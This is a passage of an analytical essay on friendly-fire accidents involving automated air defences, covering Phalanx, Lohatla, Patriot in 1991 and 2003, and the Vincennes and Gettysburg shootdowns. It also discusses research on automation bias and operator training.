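The US Army mounted Phalanx on a trailer to protect its bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It sent the first of these C-RAM systems to Iraq in the summer of 2005, and by 2008 more than 30 were guarding bases in the region. A spokesman for Raytheon, by then the gun's manufacturer, said that the systems had defeated 105 attacks, according to NavWeaps. We can't calculate a success rate from that figure without the number of attacks that got through. The Army also used C-RAM during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021.

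When Phalanx fires at sea, shells that miss fall into the water, but around Baghdad they could land on houses. C-RAM, the land version of the gun, therefore fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air when their tracer burns out.

Aircraft are the other problem, because many bases have a runway. An aircraft coming in to land passes the first two tests, since it is getting closer and heading for the place the gun defends. Speed is also a weaker guide than at sea, because a mortar bomb can be much slower than an anti-ship missile. The shape of the path is a better guide, since no airliner flies the steep curve of a mortar bomb. Crews can also load known flight paths, but these protect an aircraft only if it keeps to its path and the crew's information is current, so a pilot who diverts in an emergency may lose that protection.

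SIPRI considers the risk of hitting the wrong target higher on land than at sea. Newer automatic guns that protect cities, such as Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, have the same problem.

### The accident at Lohatla

The deadliest of these accidents involved a South African anti-aircraft gun, not a Phalanx. On 12 October 2007 it killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF Mk V, has two 35 mm barrels and can turn under motor power. It was one of eight standing in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north, on the first day that the soldiers used live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing it. No supervisor could have stopped the burst, which the defence minister told parliament lasted an eighth of a second (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007).

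People first suspected the software. ITWeb quoted an engineer named Young, who said he had seen a gun of this type go out of control several times in earlier trials. He also said he had heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control, and that South Africa had automated the guns without the company's help.

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that switches it between hand and motor drive. Neo Semono reported that the board's technical committee also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and a separate police investigation ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

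The accident is therefore better evidence of an older danger, that a motor can swing a loaded gun towards its own side faster than anyone can react. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite it as a case of a computer choosing to shoot people, but it is poor evidence for that. Outsiders could not easily check the board's reasoning. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete, but the military treated it as sensitive and an opposition party was still demanding its release.

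## Patriot: a clock error in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The Army fielded it in 1984 to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. Its missiles reach much further than Phalanx's shells, into airspace that friendly aircraft also use, so it is harder to tell enemy targets from friendly ones. In 1991 a battery failed to fire at a missile that went on to kill 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

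### What the computer decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station where the operators sit. About six batteries form a battalion, whose command post coordinates them and connects them to higher headquarters, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

The computer combines radar echoes into a track that gives an object's height, speed and direction. It then compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like the battery's own. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the computer used the speed, range, altitude and angle of descent of the aircraft lost in March 2003, and the fact that it was flying in a pair. The battery also sends the object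 an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen. They can't see the object itself, so most of what they know about it has passed through the computer's classification.

The crew sets how the system identifies tracks separately from how it fires. Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies the target but fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

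Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, and a mistake would have mattered little compared with the war itself. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. Hawley mainly objects that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does next.

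At first the Army told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. It changed that policy because intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many calculations in too little time for a person to control each step. Crews first used the mode in combat in 1991, against Iraq's Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Six Patriot batteries protected the area's airfields and ports. Alpha Battery, which was assigned to the air base, never engaged the Scud, because its radar was searching in the wrong place.

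When the radar finds a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and processes echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If it detects an object there, it confirms the track. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last echo, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary numbers, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. It dropped the rest, which made each tenth too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so after t hours

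clock error ≈ 0.000000095 × 36,000 × t ≈ 0.0034 × t seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, which is about 2,000 metres a second according to these figures. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The radar would have missed the Scud at either speed, because it lost a target once the gate had moved by half its width, or about 137 metres. That took about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for about 100.

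A slow clock need not cause this problem by itself, because nearly equal errors in two readings largely cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the errors no longer cancelled.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Its engineers released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, because they assumed that nobody ran one for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the computer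 every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

The failure counts against the argument that machines are steadier than people. Alpha Battery's tracking became less accurate the longer the system ran, much as Mackworth's volunteers got worse the longer they kept watch, and a short break would have restored it too. A different firing mode would not have helped, because the operators had no Scud track to approve or veto. They also had little chance of noticing the decline, because Patriot had no built-in data recorder and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the data revealed the error.

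The Army still thought highly of Patriot after the war. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. One of them, Theodore Postol, told Congress in 1992 that film of the engagements pointed to a high miss rate. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in Patriot made it complacent about automatic mode. The Army later reduced both the training and the experience level of Patriot crews.

### A Tornado that did not answer

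At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen then showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying directly at them, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

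Several things had gone wrong beforehand. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not display. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had little information about other aircraft in the area. The published return route had been planned without regard to the Patriots' positions.

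The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad. Programmers had based the description on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched it. The inquiry thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, but that figure may include the missile's flight and some time before the crew began to decide. The British estimate deserves the most weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from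 witnesses on both sides.

A minute is much longer than a Phalanx crew would have, and it was probably long enough to avoid the accident. The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have looked reckless to a crew that believed a missile was coming at them, and the Army had taught them to engage early.

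### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the computer in automatic mode. The computer could then select a track to engage, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military investigation's finding that one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected a missile too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident"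 that the threat was real. Two Patriot missiles were fired at one of the jets, killing its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

The Post reports that the command post ordered the launch. But Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The director either didn't know or forgot under pressure that his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. If Hawley is right, the precaution that followed the first accident helped cause the second, because it meant that a routine order to prepare the launchers could also make one fire.

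The two accounts also disagree about what was on the screen. The Post reports that the operators took the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, they saw a false missile track created by radar interference. He believes that the Patriot missile flew to where the computer had placed this false target, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft nearby.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* offers an explanation that could reconcile them. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a ghost track, the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Both batteries may therefore have been detecting the F/A-18 and showing a false missile track.

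It also explains why the second report should not have reassured the operators much. They treated the two reports as independent, although both came from similar machines with the same weakness. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each radar produces a ghost track once in 1,000 observations. If the errors were independent, both radars would produce one at the same moment only once in a million. If the same interference affects both, the chance could be close to one in 1,000, and the second battery's report would add almost no evidence.

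An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew the outcome, which the director had not known at the time. US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army's report calls this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto him. Patriot launched nothing in that incident, so it doesn't belong in a measure of how often Patriot fires at the wrong target.

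Eleven engagements are too few to estimate a precise rate. If each had carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 2 in 11 would run from about 2% to 52%. Even that range is too precise, because commanders changed their procedures after the first loss and the two mistakes had different causes. The figure shows that the danger was real, but we can't use it to judge whether Patriot was worse than another missile system or whether a later version is better.

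The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Because there were so few real targets, Patriot could correctly ignore nearly every friendly flight and still target friendly aircraft in almost a fifth of its engagements. The hypothetical border detector in the section on Korea had the same problem because deer far outnumbered infiltrators.

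The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reported nine interceptions in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board more cautiously counted eight successes and one probable success. Because the sample is so small, even a perfect record is consistent with a true success rate as low as 66%. The incoming missiles were also fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

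Still, none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. This is reasonable evidence for the military's claim about speed, since a crew working by hand could not have intercepted them. The board criticized the Army for setting up Patriot to operate largely automatically, as a heavy missile attack would require, and then using it for 30 days among many friendly aircraft.

### Hawley blames how the Army used it

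In 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre in Texas, asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". He suspected that crews lacked vigilance. Hawley's team from the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

The team traced the crews' behaviour to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without checking whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Crews trained largely through drills with fixed steps, and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to the inquiry, the culture favoured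 "trusting the system without question".

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the operators cannot tell when the computer is wrong, they will approve whatever it recommends, and the only difference between semi-automatic and automatic mode will be the time it takes to press a button. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, proposed a stricter test of human control, under which operators must decide to shoot through conscious reasoning rather than by going along with the machine.

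They also described a problem with the supervisor's job. An army automates a task because it believes the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to recognise when the machine is wrong. To do that well, the supervisor needs to understand the task at least as well as someone who does it by hand, but gets less practice.

Hawley described the general problem in an unpublished paper in 1992. Years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley writes, more modestly, that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not how many or when.

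Hawley's diagnosis fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and accepted the computer's label. More expert operators might have asked whether Iraq was likely to fire the kind of missile the label indicated. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case seems to have wanted to keep control but, by Hawley's own account, lost it because he was mistaken about the system's mode. Better training might have prevented that too, but so might a warning on his screen or a computer that would not fire on the word "ready".

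The team studied two disasters and a training system, but had no comparison group of thoroughly trained crews who had faced the same tracks with the same equipment.

### Ding blames how contractors built it

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts much of this but places the main cause earlier, in how the US military buys software. It usually uses the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and soldiers try it near the end. By then it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. Operators are left with confusing displays and known faults, and investigators later blame them for handling these badly.

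Ding finds this pattern in both wars. The engineers did not expect users to leave a battery running for days, but users at Dhahran had good reason to, because they had to guard a fixed site against missiles at any hour. Exercises before 2003 had shown that IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. He doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, because they would still have had little time and little information to overrule the computer.

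Ding's theory overlaps with Hawley's. Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who also criticises the waterfall method and calls it irreversible. They disagree mostly about whether better crews or earlier advice from crews to programmers would have helped more.

The 1991 case only partly supports Ding. As Ding argues, the programmers did not know how soldiers used the system. But GAO reports that the Army modified Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, so the process was not very rigid. The Army had also written the correction nine days before the attack, and the immediate cause of the delay was arranging flights and trucks to deliver it.

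Software development also can't explain everything that happened to the Tornado. The IFF unit that failed was in the British aircraft, and the battery's radios were still in transit. The overly broad description of a missile supports Ding's argument better, because a programmer who had talked to crews bound for Iraq could have narrowed it.

Ding's strongest contrasting case is an Air Force program that helped plan flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired it within 12 hours when demand overloaded it. This is good evidence that fast feedback helps, but the program didn't have to distinguish jets from missiles. To separate the two explanations, the Army would need to test expert crews on old software and ordinary crews on new software, using the same confusing tracks.

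### Experiments on automation bias

Both explanations depend on the assumption that people accept a computer's advice too easily. Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond to a computer's errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who relied on it caught the event 59% of the time, while students without a computer caught the same events 97% of the time. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were correct. These effects are very large, and the participants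 had no professional training and nothing at stake.

A study closer to military work suggests why Patriot might encourage such errors. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly weapons to enemy targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its wrong advice reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60% of the time, the two kinds of aid did similar damage. Patriot is more like the 80% aid that recommended a choice, because it is usually right and presents its conclusion as a symbol.

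Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest test, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their minds. The researchers also measured how much each person knew about AI.

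People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also influenced whether they switched. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short course that makes them comfortable with a system could leave them more likely to over-trust it than if they had taken no course. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them, so something else about those people may account for the pattern.

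In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide whether a particular image had been an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

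Because the advice was random, this is a clean test of deference, but an unusual one, since following the robot could never help. In 2003, by contrast, nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were against real missiles, so a crew that always agreed with the computer would have been right 82% of the time, and ignoring a real missile could have killed many people. Trusting the computer in that situation isn't necessarily a bias, but it becomes one when operators have contrary evidence, or an easy way to get some, and don't use it.

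None of these volunteers worked under the conditions of a Patriot crew. The most useful experiment would give trained operators many hours of friendly traffic, with very few missiles and even fewer false tracks, and measure how often they correctly overruled the computer and how often they let a real missile through. A remedy that helped operators reject false tracks might also lead them to let more real missiles through.

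### What the Army changed

After the second accident, the Air Force took the quickest remedy and barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without permission, even in self-defence. Patriot made no more launches in the war and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Hawley pointed out that such missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the rule prevented accidents partly by taking the weapon out of use. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when he wrote in 2017.

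The Army later replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a control called Weapon Safe. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), operators must explicitly agree to each engagement, which has the same effect as standby without the drawbacks. This restores human control over firing and removes the trap that seems to have caught the tactical director, but it doesn't help operators judge whether the computer is right.

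Other changes addressed that problem. The Army added satellite radios to battalion command posts so crews could compare tracks with higher headquarters, and improved the software that classifies objects. Britain's inquiry recommended more research into IFF failures, and the senior officer who reviewed it called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The check and the warning would have helped the Tornado's crew, who could have followed the procedures for a broken IFF set if they had known theirs was broken.

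A large test in 2006 was less encouraging. The Army tried new Patriot software together with a battalion fire coordination centre, which was meant to give more people a better view of the battle than two operators in a van could have. Hawley found that the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the unit was poorly prepared, it is hard to judge the new equipment, but the result suggests that new software could not fix the problem without better crews.

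Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school on training in which soldiers practised difficult cases under expert instructors and received detailed feedback, instead of repeating drills. The demonstration did well on the team's criteria, and units could then buy the extra training equipment. Few adopted the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program that Army researchers developed and tested to show less experienced crews how experts decide whether to engage.

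By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and it taught operators to question the computer's classification. But it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley wants the Army to keep automatic mode. In a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, a crew that checked every track could fall behind and let some missiles through. But he wants crews to know when to leave the computer alone and when to doubt it, which he thinks takes years of practice that the Army's personnel system rarely allows.

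## Aircraft mistaken for attackers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Warships that fire long-range missiles share Patriot's problem, because airliners and friendly jets use the same airspace as attackers. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both ships had the Aegis combat system, which can fire without an order, but in both cases the captain decided to fire.

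### Aegis and its settings

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its main radar, the SPY-1, follows many aircraft at once, and the computers sort the tracks, match weapons to targets and share this information with other ships. In 1988 Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, wrote that identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment".

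A crew chooses how much of an engagement Aegis carries out. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the settings in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct each step, and the intermediate settings hand more of the work to the computer. In Auto-Special, the most automated setting, Aegis fires at any track that meets certain criteria unless someone stops it. The crew writes those criteria beforehand as "doctrine statements", which can refer to a track's speed, height, position and identity. A ship can therefore let the computer engage fast, low missiles and keep every other decision for people. This is a finer choice than Patriot crews had in 2003.

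### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the morning from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. One of the ship's guns was out of action, and the ship turned hard to aim the other, at one point heeling sharply.

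The crew had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Intelligence reports had warned of something unusual over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. After Iraqi missiles hit the *Stark* in 1987, the Navy had also told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the time for the final decision at less than a minute.

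The crew mislabelled the aircraft early on. A sailor sent an IFF query and saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. His equipment accepted replies only from a chosen area, which he had to move by hand to follow the target, and he had set it on Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. It appeared only once. The ship's main radar system held only a Mode III reply, the kind that airliners send, but by then the crew had entered the track as an F-14.

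One officer suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings. It had left 27 minutes later than any scheduled flight, and it was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor. Rogers thought this was odd for an airliner, although the corridor was 20 miles wide.

Rogers obtained permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from an attacker. In the last minute and 40 seconds, the officer advising him on air threats told him that it had left its route and was diving at the ship. Rogers decided to fire when it was about nine miles away.

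| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Falling rapidly |
| Speed | Rising gradually | Rising during an attack run |
| IFF | A Mode III reply, plus one stray military reply | An Iranian military aircraft |
| Course | Steady, within the air corridor | A turn towards the ship |

People with similar information could assess the aircraft correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* judged it non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, and turned their attention elsewhere.

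### How a climb became a descent

The false report of a descent began with the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed details of tracks to the rest of the team. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, he repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height. Three others on watch supported him, though the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

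Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony and the tapes disagreed so sharply. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was coming. He worried that the gun battle was distracting his superiors, so he used every gap on the radio circuit to warn them, and by the end he was shouting. Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

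The evidence hardly supports a stronger word than "may", because the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and nobody could observe the same crew handling the same tracks without a gun battle. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software that also covers Patriot, Jeffrey Ding gives two other explanations.

The first involves track numbers. Aegis had labelled the airliner 4474, but the *Sides* was tracking it as 4131, and the computers may have merged the two tracks under the second number. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the height of 4474 would have received that of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. The screen did not warn the crew of such a change.

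The other, simpler explanation is that a hurried sailor may have mistaken the distance for the height, since both appeared as numbers. The coordinator remembered reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine, and the distance was falling each time.

The track-number account best explains why several people made the same mistake. If it's right, Aegis's record of the airliner was accurate, but some of the crew were looking at the record of a different aircraft. The usual summary, that Aegis supplied good data and a frightened crew misread it, would then be only half true. Stress could still have mattered, since a calm operator would have been more likely to notice that the numbers had jumped.

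The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought a correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion.

### The missing arrow and the missing check

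The large screens in front of Rogers showed a flat map of the area. An aircraft's altitude appeared as a number on a separate small display, which did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had objected to this in the mid-1970s. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment during the Vietnam War, and he pressed for an indicator of how fast a contact's altitude was changing. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming at my boss". As he remembered it, the Navy's part in designing the displays was to read a long specification and then attend one meeting of a few hours.

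After the disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs visited a mock-up of the control room and recommended, much as Jaffe had, that the large screen show the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact. He also wanted the most important information in one place, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. The Vincennes case supports Ding's argument about software development more strongly than anything in the Patriot cases, because an engineer had identified the defect long before the shootdown.

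Tests at sea had not exposed the problem. Congress's audit agency, which finished its interviews before the disaster, found that Aegis crews in trials could often guess the direction, timing and type of a mock attack. Such tests give little idea of how a crew will handle an ambiguous aircraft during another fight.

The display made the check awkward but still possible. Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers had the small readout directly in front of him, and that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer testified that he had trusted the people reporting to him and "had no reason to doubt them".

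Rogers had also unintentionally weakened the checks by moving his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him. A much less experienced officer took over the post that was supposed to filter the radar operators' reports. Crist thought the move sensible but conceded that it had removed a double check. Rogers did not normally use the small readout, and he spent the last three minutes mainly on the speedboats, which he considered the greater danger.

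The reviewers found no culpable conduct and supported Rogers's decision, given what he had heard. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the investigation report and none to RCA.

### Research on decisions under stress

Crist also proposed that the Navy study how stress affects the people who run complicated warships, and include the effects of overload in its battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which worked on displays and training.

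One result was a prototype display that addressed several of the *Vincennes*' problems. It plotted a contact's height and distance over time, so the crew could see whether it was climbing or descending. It also listed the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, which makes it harder to forget facts that don't fit the crew's view. In 1996 Jeffrey Morrison, Richard Kelly and Susan Hutchins reported a test of the display with eight experienced command teams. The teams worked through simulated encounters near a coast using their usual equipment, with or without the prototype. With it, they spent less time asking one another what was going on, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats.

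These are encouraging findings from a small group. But more defensive action is an improvement only when the threat is real, and for airliner safety the most important finding would be how often teams fired at something harmless. An experiment with eight teams could show that a display reduced that mistake only if the teams made it fairly often.

The training work focused on how a team shares information. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), taught naval officers to recognise rising stress and change how they worked together. For example, leaders learned to give short, regular summaries, and other team members learned to offer information before anyone asked. The trained teams did better in simulated air defence than a comparison group. Other researchers in the programme taught crews to review their own performance after an exercise, including whether they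 had caught and corrected each other's errors.

The crew of the *Vincennes* lacked that last skill when a shouted report reached the captain without anyone checking it. Navy investigators found the same skill missing on the *Gettysburg* 36 years later.

### The *Gettysburg* and the jets that had already landed

The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of a group of warships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On the night of 21 December 2024 the carrier's aircraft attacked the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. Some of the returning jets turned back to help defend the ships. When they came in to land, early on 22 December, the cruiser's crew mistook them for missiles.

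The Navy's 152-page investigation, released a year later, describes a crew that knew little about the aircraft it was protecting. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew had no part in planning that night's attack, and its control-room team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

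The equipment that should have filled this gap was failing. Air Force Times reported that Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. and had worked poorly for weeks. The IFF equipment had several intermittent faults. The screen sometimes displayed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted military mode), or failed to attach a reply to the right track. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

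The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the SPY-1's coverage until shortly before the ship fired. A radar plane overhead, which might have given an independent view, had a faulty radar, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The control-room watch was also changing over, and the sailors on duty when the ship fired did not know that the IFF equipment was not working.

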